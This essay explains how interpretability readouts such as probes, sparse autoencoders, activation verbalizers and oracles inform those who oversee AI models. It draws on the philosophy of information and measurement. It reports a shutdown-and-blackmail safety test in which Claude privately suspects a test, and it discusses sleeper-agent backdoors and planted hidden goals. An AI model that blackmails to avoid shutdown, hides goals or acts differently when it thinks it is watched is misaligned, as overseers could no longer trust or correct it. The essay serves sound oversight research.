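# When readouts of an AI model's internal state inform the people who oversee it

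## How a model's activations become something an overseer can judge by

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. Its developers design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the model learns from it, and they cannot look up why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability research looks for the reasons in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing a reply. Some interpretability tools turn activations into a readout, which is something an overseer can look at, such as a score, a list of topics or a paragraph of English. The overseer is whoever has to judge the model, either a person or another AI system.

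People want readouts because a model's written answer can leave out things that matter. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one of the company's own safety tests, in which Claude, its language model, works in a simulated office. Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and receives information it could use to blackmail him. In some runs Claude did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but a readout of its internal numbers contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If that readout is right, Claude's good behavior in the test is weaker evidence about how it would behave elsewhere.

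### Activations

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to the list. An activation is the list as it stands at one layer and one token. A prompt of a thousand tokens in a model of fifty layers produces fifty thousand activations, so anyone who inspects one sees only a sample of the model's internal state.

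A developer can print every number in a model's activations, but the printout is useless to a person because it consists of thousands of unlabeled decimals. Labeling them one at a time mostly fails because, as Barez and colleagues describe, a single unit in the network often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Researchers have had more success with directions, which are fixed patterns across many numbers. A pattern that corresponds to a recognizable concept is called a feature.

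Some of what a model computes may not match any concept people already have. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small model that learned modular addition, the kind of addition used for hours on a clock. The model learned a method based on Fourier transforms instead of adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

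### Four kinds of readout

The plainest readout is a probe score. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from prompts they have already sorted, for instance into requests for help with a cyberattack and harmless requests. The simplest version has one weight for each position in the list, and its score is

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j, w is the list of weights and n is the number of tokens. A last step squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. What the overseer sees is one number, say 0.97, and whether it lies above a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed more elaborate probes of this sort, and their findings informed the ones that Google has deployed in its Gemini models. The overseer there need not be a person at all. In the arrangement with the lowest error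 in their tests (with wide error bars), a low score let the prompt through, a high score flagged it, and a language model judged the 8% or so in between.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives the overseer a list of features instead of a single number. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a very large stock. Nobody picks the features beforehand; training favors a set that reconstructs the activations accurately while using few features at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features, and found that fewer than 300 were active on an average token. For each feature, the overseer sees its strength, a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and snippets of the texts that activate it most, with the relevant words highlighted. A person or a language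 model writes the label by interpreting what the snippets have in common. These SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the list omits the rest.

An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation in place of a word and describes it in prose. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), developers train the verbalizer together with a second model that learns to rebuild the activation from the description. An overseer using an NLA sees a few short paragraphs with headings. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and ran an NLA on the activation at the end of that line. The description repeatedly mentioned rabbits before Claude had written any of the second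 line, which ended in "rabbit." The description also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket," which does not appear in the prompt. Researchers call this kind of false claim a confabulation.

An activation oracle is similar to a verbalizer, except that it takes questions. The overseer selects some activations, asks about them in ordinary English, and gets a sentence back. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this on twenty models that had each learned to play a version of the game Taboo, hinting at a secret word such as "moon" without ever using it. The researchers collected activations from prompts that did not contain the word and asked the oracle to name it. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The overseer can't tell from an answer whether it is right, because the training did not teach the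 oracle to express uncertainty.

A tool's encoding is the rule it uses to map internal states to readouts. A simple probe's encoding is a list of weights that anyone can print, though few people could make sense of it. Verbalizers and oracles produce the readouts that are easiest to read, but their encodings are the hardest to inspect because each is a whole language model. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle gives answers without exposing the reasoning behind them.

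### Steering

Researchers can also write to activations. In steering, they add a direction to a model's activations while the model is running and watch whether its behavior changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the rule

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where h is the original activation, Δ is the direction and α sets the strength. The model gets a push in the direction Δ, and the push is α times as long as the activation itself.

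To find a steering direction for the couplet, the researchers edited the NLA's description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The NLA's second model turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and the researchers used the difference as Δ. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although it worked only about half the time and some of the verses were odd.

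A skeptic could reply that the push simply made the word "mouse" more likely, with no rhyme plan involved. Another of their experiments is harder to dismiss this way. A user asked Claude for a random odd number, but earlier instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered with the difference at a single token. Odd answers increased more than they did with a random push, even though the edit added no odd number to the text for Claude to repeat.

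### From internal state to decision

A readout is one of four links in a chain: the model's internal state, the readout, the overseer's belief about the model, and the overseer's decision, such as releasing the model or blocking a reply. A parent who takes a sick child's temperature relies on the same sort of chain, and it can fail at any of the four links.

An activation comes from one layer and one token, so it may miss the state that matters, just as a parent who takes a child's temperature at noon can miss a fever that comes at night, even with a working thermometer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rhyme steering failed half the time, and they suggest one possible reason is that the plan has most of its effect at a different layer or is spread across several tokens.

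A readout can also indicate something that isn't there, as a thermometer can show a fever when a child has just drunk hot tea. Probes are prone to this because they can respond to something that merely tends to accompany the property they are meant to detect. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, in a prompt set independent of the main tests. A threshold chosen on one dataset also failed to carry over to another. Verbalizers have an equivalent fault, confabulation, and the evidence on whether training makes it worse is mixed. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, finds that under the established recipe for training NLAs, the descriptions become more useful for predicting behavior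 but also include more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found a substantial rate of false claims, but it stayed roughly flat during training. Both findings may well hold, since they studied Claude models and Chen studied Qwen, Gemma and Apertus.

An accurate reading can still leave the overseer's beliefs unchanged. This can happen when the overseer doesn't know how to interpret it, like a parent who grew up with Celsius, sees 102 on a Fahrenheit thermometer and doesn't know whether to worry. It also happens when the reading only repeats what the overseer already knew. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and then answering from that text. Even a correct answer of this kind adds nothing for an overseer who already has the transcript open. A readout has an informative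 effect only if it brings the overseer's beliefs about the internal state closer to the truth.

The last step is the decision, which new information may not change. The parent now knows the child has a fever, but had already decided to keep the child home because of a rash. Similarly, a readout might show an auditor that a model had recognized a test as a test, and the company might still release the model based on its test scores.

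### Two causal claims

The claim that a readout is causally connected to a model's internal state can mean either of two things, one much easier to establish than the other.

They may mean that the state causes the readout. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the interventionist account of causation, on which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed. By this standard, the activations cause the output of nearly any tool that takes them as input, because changing the activations changes the score. Even a probe with random weights would pass, just as a thermometer with no scale still responds to temperature.

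Or they may mean that the state the readout picks up also causes the model's behavior. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Somebody with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word. Similarly, a probe can be highly accurate at decoding information that the model's later layers never use, such as leftovers from earlier processing. Barez and colleagues call this the probe causality problem. For their SAE features, Templeton and colleagues tried to show that a concept was reliably present in the text whenever its feature was active, and separately that changing the feature's strength changed what the model did. Even showing that the concept is reliably present takes more than causal contact, since the random probe would fail. Steering experiments like the rabbit one give evidence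 about whether a state influences behavior.

How much that influence matters depends on the overseer's goal. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. The researchers gave a model pairs of short exchanges asking whether it was doing something dangerous, with one exchange in each pair ending in "yes" and the other in "no". They subtracted the average activation for the "no" exchanges from the average for the "yes" exchanges, then scored new inputs by how far their activations pointed in the resulting direction. These exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior, yet the score ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

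A direction that separates triggered from ordinary activations is enough for a filter that only has to raise an alarm. Somebody who wants to know why the model misbehaves learns very little from it, and should be wary of concluding that the direction represents danger. MacDiarmid and colleagues' own explanation was that the two sets of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

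### Whether the overseer must understand the encoding

The sleeper-agent score sorted inputs correctly without anyone needing to know what the direction meant. There are four main answers to the question of whether a readout like that informs its overseer on its own or only if the overseer also understands the encoding.

- A readout can inform without anyone understanding its encoding, provided that somebody has calibrated it, which means establishing from cases with a known internal state how often each reading goes with each state.
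- The overseer must be able to understand the encoding, and a reliable signal alone does not suffice.
- A readout informs only if the overseer judges the model better with it than without it.
- Evidence from inside the model counts only when behavior that people can check backs it up.

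## The view that a calibrated signal is enough, even if nobody understands the encoding

Most people who own a smoke alarm could not explain how it detects smoke, but they are still right to respond when it goes off. Early users of thermometers understood even less. Galileo measured temperature in 1592 by watching air contract and draw water up a tube, and Fahrenheit invented his mercury thermometer about a century later. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* points out that physicists firmly established the laws of energy conservation only after 1850. A person can read a thermometer without a theory of heat, but the article warns against making too much of this history, because whoever builds and calibrates a precise thermometer does rely on some theory of heat.

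A probe could work the same way. An overseer may not know what the probe's direction in activation space represents, but someone else can calibrate the probe on models whose goals they already know and give the overseer its error rates. Calibration also turns a temperature sensor into a measuring instrument, according to Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine.

### What an alarm means

Suppose a company audits a large number of models, and 1% of them have a hidden goal. Its probe alarms on 90% of the models that have one and on 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal, and 90 of those set off the alarm. So do 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, so an auditor who sees an alarm should put the chance of a hidden goal at 15.4%:

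P(goal | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.154

When the probe doesn't flag anything, the chance falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The auditor can calculate both figures without knowing anything about the probe's weights.

Now suppose the false-alarm rate is really 20%. The probe still catches 90 models with hidden goals, but it also alarms on 1,980 without them, so a model that sets off the alarm has a 4.3% chance of having a hidden goal. An auditor who trusts the old rate raises her estimate from 1% to 15.4%, which is 11 percentage points too high. If she had ignored the probe, her estimate would have been only about 3 points too low. The probe's weights and the causal connection between the activations and the score are the same as before, so even a readout with that connection intact can push its overseer away from the truth if its calibration is wrong.

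The meaning of an alarm also depends on how likely the auditor thought a hidden goal was beforehand. If she had already noticed something odd in the model's behavior, she might start from 10% or 30%. The probe in this table always catches 90% of hidden goals.

| Estimate before the alarm | After an alarm, with 5% false alarms | After an alarm, with 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
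| 10% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 30% | 88.5% | 65.9% |

### How much information the alarm carries

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to define exactly when one thing carries information about another. In his summary of his 1981 book, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, proposes that a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

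where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A gas gauge carries the information that there is gas left in the tank only if, given its reading, there is certain to be some.

Because k differs between receivers, one signal can carry different information to each. Dretske's example is a chess player who learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that other pieces occupy all but one of the remaining squares it could have moved to, she learns where it is. Otherwise, she learns only that this square is ruled out. Similarly, in an audit, an engineer who planted a hidden goal in a test model gets no information about the goal from an alarm, because its probability was already 1 given what she knew.

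Apart from k (what the receiver already knows), Dretske treats information as objective, so it is in the signal whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. This fits the calibration view, because a score can then carry information even if nobody understands the encoding. But an overseer can't use information that nobody can extract. The rival notion of usable information counts only what an observer could extract with a limited set of prediction rules.

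Dretske also describes how information gets from a signal into a belief. A host and her friend agree on a secret knock: three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. If that pattern makes her believe her friend has arrived, she knows her friend is there. If any knock would have convinced her, and somebody else could have been at the door, she doesn't know it even when she is right. By the same reasoning, an auditor who would have suspected a model regardless of its score has learned nothing from the score.

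Dretske's definition is too strict for the probe, however, because it requires certainty. After an alarm, the chance that the model has a hidden goal is 15.4%, so by his definition the alarm doesn't carry the information that the model has one. Even 99% would not be enough. Dretske required certainty partly because high probability isn't enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, without looking, does not know that it is red. A lower threshold would also let information be lost along a chain in which every link met the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, for example, a copy might make it 91% likely that the original document had certain words, and those words might make a fact 91% likely, but the copy alone may leave the fact less than 90% likely.

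Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, replied that Dretske was describing an idealized world. Physicists count particles with Geiger counters that miss some particles and sometimes click when there is none, and Suppes thought it absurd to say that their experiments convey no information. Nor was he troubled that information is lost along a chain of copies, because people expect copying errors and plan for them.

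Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, repairs the definition by separating two things that Dretske had run together. A signal carries information about a state if it changes the probability of that state, relative to some background data. How probable the state is afterwards is a separate matter, which Scarantino calls the degree of overall support. To measure the change produced by a single signal, Scarantino uses

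log₂ [ P(state | signal) / P(state) ]

which gives the answer in bits, each bit being a doubling of the probability. The alarm carries 3.9 bits about the hidden goal if the false-alarm rate is 5%, and 2.1 bits if it is 20%. In both cases the alarm is informative and also probably false. The calibration view needs this looser sense of information, since very few probes would ever meet Dretske's standard.

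### From a score to a claim about the model

Dretske wrote that nobody hesitates to say an attendant who consults a pressure gauge knows the pressure in the boiler. Suppes objected that the most the attendant could know is the reading on the gauge.

Philosophers of measurement distinguish these two things by name, as an instrument's indication and a measurement outcome (Eran Tal, *Measurement in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An indication is a property of the instrument once it has finished measuring, such as the digits on its display. An outcome is a claim about the object being measured, usually with an estimate of the uncertainty, for example that its mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%.

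A probe score of 0.97 is an indication, which describes the probe, while an outcome is a claim about the model, such as that it has a 15.4% chance of having a hidden goal. When scores lie between 0 and 1, an auditor can easily confuse the two and read 0.97 as a 97% chance.

Inferring an outcome from an indication requires assumptions about the object, the instrument, its surroundings and its calibration. Tal notes that people who model the measurement process differently can infer different outcomes from the same indications, as two auditors would if one assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% and the other 20%. So even on the calibration view, an overseer who doesn't understand the encoding needs to know, or trust someone who knows, what the alarm is for, how common hidden goals are, and which models the error rates came from. Those rates are hard to establish because nobody can look at a hidden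 goal directly to check whether the probe was right.

Whether anyone can observe a model's internal state in this way depends on what counts as observation. The philosopher Dudley Shapere argued in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982) that scientists use the word for much more than perception. His main example was the detection of neutrinos, particles that reach the Earth from the center of the sun, most likely without interference. Light from the center, by contrast, interacts many times before it leaves the sun. Ahmed (2025), in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, quotes Shapere's definition, which has two conditions for directly observing something: an appropriate receptor, which can be an apparatus, receives information from it, and nothing interferes with that information along the way. On this account, astronomers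 who detect neutrinos directly observe the center of the sun, although nobody could ever see it.

Good and bad probes alike easily meet the condition about interference, because software can copy activations exactly. Ahmed argues more generally that scientists can gain confidence in an observation by calibrating their instruments and testing them in other ways, not only by ruling out interference. *Shapere on Observation* objects that Shapere's examples are probabilistic while his definition is absolute, much as Suppes objected to Dretske.

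Ahmed also objects that although nobody needs to perceive the raw data, somebody has to understand what they mean, because an apparatus can't decide on an observational result by itself. A supporter of calibration can accept this, since error rates let the overseer say what an alarm means.

Ahmed then imagines a receptor intelligent enough to capture the data, interpret them and write the report, and worries that people would lose control of the process because it is opaque. Activation verbalizers and oracles are a modest version of that receptor. The calibration view at least offers a way to judge them, by counting how often their reports are right when the answer is known.

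### Mr. Truetemp

The best-known objection to relying on a signal one doesn't understand comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (2022) reprints his story. A surgeon implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that accurately measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp doesn't know about the device. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts without reflection and never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but does not know the temperature, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about it are reliable.

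Lehrer aimed the story at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The story is also awkward for Dretske, who, as Jaeger (2004) explains, counts a belief as knowledge when the corresponding information causes it. An overseer would be in Truetemp's position if she believed whatever a light on her screen indicated without knowing that anyone had ever tested it.

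One response is that Truetemp does know the temperature, in an undemanding sense. UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* suggest a compromise like this, using Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which requires no reflection, and reflective knowledge, which Lehrer was analyzing. Animal knowledge may be enough for an automated filter, since it blocks the right prompts if its error rates are low, and nobody expects it to reflect on them.

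Other philosophers have questioned the example itself. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* (Beebe, 2004) argues that Lehrer left out so much detail that readers fill the gaps with mistaken assumptions about Truetemp's situation. *The instability of philosophical intuitions* (Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, 2008) found that people's judgments about Truetemp changed depending on which other cases, if any, they had already considered. That is a reason not to rely heavily on these judgments alone.

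Alvin Plantinga's reply, quoted in the blog post exapologist (2010), *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample*, better explains what has gone wrong. Truetemp presumably thinks he is built like other people, and he knows that none of them can sense the exact temperature. Everyone he meets scoffs at his claim that he can. He therefore has good reason to distrust his thoughts about the temperature, but he believes them anyway.

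An auditor with a calibrated probe is better placed than Truetemp because she knows she is using an instrument and has its error rates. Suppose the surgeon told Truetemp about the device and showed him a year of its readings next to those of a thermometer. He would then have a reason to think his thoughts are reliable, which Lehrer says he lacks, without knowing any more about how the device turns heat into thoughts. The story is therefore a good argument that an overseer needs grounds for trusting the calibration, but not that she needs to study the encoding.

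*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* criticizes Truetemp's conduct. He has never practiced telling the temperature, as an archer practices shooting, so his reliability isn't a skill of his own. He also isn't curious about where his thoughts about the temperature come from, although the paper blames the surgeon for that. An auditor can address both faults by practicing on test models, checking afterwards whether she was right, and asking who calibrated the probe and how.

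### Inputs unlike the calibration cases

A more practical worry is that error rates hold only for cases like those used to measure them. Dretske discusses a similar issue with what he calls channel conditions, the things people hold fixed when they say that a gauge carries information. The spring in a gauge could weaken, or the resistance of its wires could change. Dretske leaves such possibilities out of the calculation because nothing would carry information if they all counted. He admits that deciding which conditions are stable enough to ignore is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic.

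This concession is small for an ordinary gauge but may be large for a probe, because the model a company most needs to audit is usually its newest, and a new model can't have been among the calibration cases. The probes that flagged harmless prompts because they sounded harmful show that error rates can change a lot even when only the prompts change.

A signal can pass calibration while depending on the wrong property. Dretske imagines a world in which every sphere happens to be plastic. A signal there could depend on an object's being a sphere without depending on its being plastic, and it would stop being a reliable sign of plastic once somebody made a wooden ball. Similarly, suppose researchers calibrate a probe on models in which they planted hidden goals by training them on short invented documents. The probe's score may depend on that style of training rather than on the hidden goal.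 It would then look excellent in calibration but fail on a model that had acquired a hidden goal another way.

Galileo had this problem with his telescope. Ahmed recounts that Galileo tested it successfully on objects on Earth and sent out copies so that others could repeat his observations, but people still disputed the mountains he reported on the moon. Accepting the mountains required assuming that the moon was enough like the Earth for light and shadow to mean the same thing there. Many people rejected the Copernican theory behind that assumption, so more tests on Earth would not have settled the dispute.

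One reply is that all instruments have a limited range, and their users deal with this by rechecking them. *Type A evaluations for calibration designs*, from a handbook by the American standards institute NIST, says that uncertainty estimates must allow for changes in the measurement process over time. An auditor can also watch for problems without understanding the encoding. In the example above, the probe should raise an alarm on about 6% of all models, so a rise to 21% would show that something has changed.

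However, the auditor can't tell from the count alone what has changed. The false-alarm rate may have risen to 20%, in which case an alarm means a 4.3% chance of a hidden goal. Or the probe may be working as before while the share of models with hidden goals has risen from 1% to about 18%, in which case an alarm means a chance of about 80%. The auditor has to investigate some of the models by other means to find out which.

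Understanding the mechanism can help people predict errors in conditions they haven't tested. Tal gives the example of a measuring rod that changes length with temperature. An equation for thermal expansion lets people correct for this even at temperatures where they have never tested the rod. Somebody who knows why a probe works might likewise foresee which new models it will give wrong readings for, while somebody who knows only its error rates has to wait for the mistakes. Someone who holds the calibration view can accept that a specialist should have this understanding, as with thermometers, and still deny that every overseer needs it. At present, though, there may be no specialist who has it for a given probe.

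### States that nobody thought to probe for

A probe for hidden goals may not detect that a model has noticed it is being tested, just as a smoke alarm doesn't detect carbon monoxide. When the probe detects nothing, the remaining 0.1% chance of a hidden goal covers only the kinds of hidden goals its builders calibrated it on. The calibration doesn't support an overseer's conclusion that the model is safe in general.

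This limit is built into ordinary measurement. Tal describes an account by Bas van Fraassen in which background theory specifies the possible states of an object, and a measurement then narrows them down. If the theory omits a state, no reading will indicate it.

Dretske's account of perception helps describe what is lost when a probe reads an activation. Someone who glances around a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without coming to believe that there are 28, because she didn't count them. Her experience contained that information, but she didn't extract it. To recognize something, a perceiver has to pick out one piece of information and discard the rest, as the statement "that is an apple" leaves out the apple's color and size. Similarly, a probe keeps the information in an activation that bears on one question and discards everything else, including the answers to questions nobody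 has asked yet.

Developers could build more probes, but each new one adds false alarms. If 20 probes each look for a different problem with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent, a model with none of the problems has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Raising the thresholds would lower that chance, but the probes would then miss more of the real problems.

Sparse autoencoders and activation verbalizers don't require anyone to choose the questions beforehand, which also makes them much harder to calibrate. Researchers will have measured error rates on cases with known answers for few of an autoencoder's millions of features. A verbalizer can describe a model in a sentence that no tool has written before. Researchers could measure how often its sentences are true overall or for broad types of claim, but the most important sentence in an audit may be unusual. To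 judge it, an overseer would have only a rough average and whatever she can understand of the sentence and how the tool produced it.

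## The view that the overseer must be able to understand the encoding

On the view that an overseer must understand the encoding, she can't act on a readout until she can decode it, however closely it depends on the model's internal state. Similarly, an army that intercepts an enemy's encrypted plans can't act on them until somebody breaks the code.

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use the intercepted messages to show that the standard measure of information, the mathematician Claude Shannon's mutual information, ignores limits on the reader's computing power. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, for a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader could break the code, so the encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, even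 though an army without the key could learn little from them.

### Information for a limited reader

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with one who has only a certain set of prediction rules, which they call V. Each rule f takes a readout x and gives a probability to every possible state y. It also gives probabilities for when there is no readout, written ∅. The rule's loss in a particular case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true state, so a rule that gave the truth a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/8 loses 3 bits. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that the rules in V can achieve:

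H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[∅](y) ]

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ]

The first line is the reader's uncertainty without the readout and the second is her uncertainty with it. The difference is the predictive V-information, or usable information:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

The two measures have different implications for what processing can achieve. Shannon's obeys the data processing inequality, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), which means that no computation t on data X can increase the data's mutual information with any other variable Y. By that measure, no readout can be more informative than a printout of the activations it was computed from, even though the printout is useless to a person.

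Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. With unlimited computation, someone who has the public key could work out either the plain text or the encrypted text from the other, so both have the same mutual information with, for example, the message's topic. But a person can predict the topic only from the plain text. Decrypting the message therefore raises the usable information from about zero by doing computation that the reader couldn't do herself, and interpretability tools are valuable for the same reason.

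How much a reader can use also depends on what she already has. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define a conditional version:

I_V(Z → Y | W) = H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | Z, W)

For an auditor, Z could be a readout and W the transcript of the conversation. An oracle that only reconstructs the transcript adds no information, in Shannon's sense, for an auditor who already has it. It could still add usable information if the transcript were a hundred thousand words long and the auditor would never have found the relevant line.

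### Eight states in code

Suppose a model has eight equally likely internal states, one for each way it can classify its input: test, joke, math, code, poem, news, chat or quiz. A tool detects the state perfectly but displays its name with each letter shifted three places forward in the alphabet, so "test" becomes "whvw" and "joke" becomes "mrnh".

Without the readout, the best anyone can do is give each state a probability of 1/8, for a log loss of 3 bits. Each code word corresponds to exactly one state, so the mutual information between code word and state is 3 bits. How much an overseer learns from the readout depends on what she can do with the code words.

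| Overseer | Average loss with the readout | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Can make nothing of the code words | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Recognizes only "whvw" | 2.46 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Has a table of all eight code words | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Knows that the letters have moved three places | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The overseer who recognizes only "whvw" sees it one time in eight, and then she loses no information. The rest of the time she can rule out "test", but seven states remain possible, so she loses log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. Her average loss is 7/8 of that, or about 2.46 bits.

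The third overseer makes it hard to argue from the formal theory that understanding is necessary. Somebody could have made her table by calibration alone. She doesn't know why "whvw" means "test", but she still gets all 3 bits. For the information to be usable, the overseer must be able to decode the readout, and a table is enough for that.

The rule becomes useful when a ninth state appears. If the model takes its input to be a trap, the tool displays "wuds". The overseer who knows the rule shifts the letters back and reads "trap". The overseer who has only the table can tell that the state is new but not what it is. If she had assumed that only the eight states were possible, she gave the true state a probability of zero, and her loss is infinite.

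She could not have foreseen the problem from the original measurements, because both overseers scored 3 bits on the eight familiar states. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, note that estimates of usable information assume that the cases used to find the best rule and those used to measure it come from the same distribution. A probe's error rates depend on the same assumption, so measuring information this way has the same problem with unfamiliar models as the calibration view.

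The definition also assumes that the reader uses the best rule in V, and Xu and colleagues require that she can always ignore the readout, so usable information is never negative. But a real overseer can misread a code word and act on the mistake. Frey and Ethayarajh use a version for single cases that can be negative, and the same calculation applies to a confused reader. If she is 90% sure that "mrnh" means "math" and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other seven states, she gives "joke" a probability of 1.4%. If "joke" is the correct meaning, her log loss is 6.1 bits, compared with 3 if she had never looked at the readout.

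How much a text informs also depends on who reads it. Frey and Ethayarajh analyzed more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and measured how well a language model could predict from a listing whether an AI agent would select the product. Listings created after the release of ChatGPT had 0.143 bits more information that a machine could use, which is more than 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with people, the information they could use changed little or not at all. The overseer in an audit may also be an AI system, and a readout may inform that system without informing a person.

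### What seeing requires

The philosopher David Lewis discusses a similar puzzle about vision in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (1980). He starts from the idea that someone sees if the scene before his eyes causes a visual experience that matches it. He describes a blind man with electrodes in his brain that, when switched on, give him the experience of a particular landscape. A light meter on the man's head switches them on whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough. By chance, the man is facing just such a landscape in bright light. The scene causes a matching experience, but Lewis concludes that the man doesn't see.

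Lewis contrasts him with somebody who wears a prosthetic eye, in which a small television camera feeds a computer that stimulates the brain. Lewis thinks this person does see, even though the process is nothing like normal vision. The device doesn't have to work often, either. If a loose wire usually spoils the picture, the wearer still sees whenever the wire touches its contact.

For Lewis, the difference lies in what would have happened had the scene been different. He requires a large class of possible scenes, divided into many groups, such that

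1. any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it, and
2. scenes from different groups would cause different experiences.

Lewis says that seeing "is a capacity to discriminate." The man with the light meter does not see the scene in front of him, because he can only tell bright from dark and would have had the same experience in front of any bright scene.

The light meter does have causal contact with the scene, since the man would have had no such experience in the dark. A readout could have the same fault. A verbalizer might write "the model suspects a test" whenever an activation has some common property, such as being unusually large, and "ordinary request" otherwise. When the model suspects a test and the activation is large, the sentence is true and the internal state caused it. But a joke or a poem that produced a large activation would have led to the same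 sentence. With only two possible sentences, the readout could carry at most 1 of the 3 bits needed to distinguish eight equally likely states.

Lewis's account of content also favors the demand for understanding. He holds that an experience matches a scene if its content is correct, and that its content is roughly what it tends to make people believe. People draw different conclusions from the same experience, so he counts only the beliefs it would produce in almost everyone. By this standard "whvw" has next to no content that could match the model's state, because it makes almost nobody believe anything about tests.

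Lewis does not say that a coded experience could never amount to seeing. He considers a person whose experience systematically fails to match the scene but who knows how to infer the truth from it, much like the overseer with the table. He finds the case unclear and leaves it undecided, claiming only that his conditions are sufficient for seeing, not that they are necessary. He also sees no need to limit how a prosthetic eye might work, and he never requires the wearer to understand it. His account therefore supports requiring that readouts lead to true beliefs across many different states, but not that overseers know how the tool produces the readouts.

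In a more controversial case of Lewis's, a man's eye works perfectly, but a censor is ready to ensure that he has one particular experience whatever is in front of him. Today the scene happens to cause that experience, so the censor does nothing. Lewis denies that the man sees, because he couldn't have told this scene from any other, though Lewis admits it's tempting to say that he does. *Censored Vision*, a reply to Lewis, distinguishes the visual mechanism from outside interference that can stop the experience from depending on the scene. Whatever the right answer is about vision, an overseer should side with Lewis. If a readout would have been "no hidden goal" for every possible model, she learns nothing from it about this one, even if the tool was working normally this time.

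### Explanations and track records

An overseer who has only a table knows that the code words have been right before, but needs the rule to know why. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that researchers who study models' internal workings should believe a claim because of the content of its explanation. They compare a model treated as a black box to an oracle that issues prophecies. A prophecy contains no explanation, so anyone who believes it must rely on something else, such as the oracle's track record. A calibrated probe is an oracle in the same sense, since an auditor relies on its error rates to trust its alarms.

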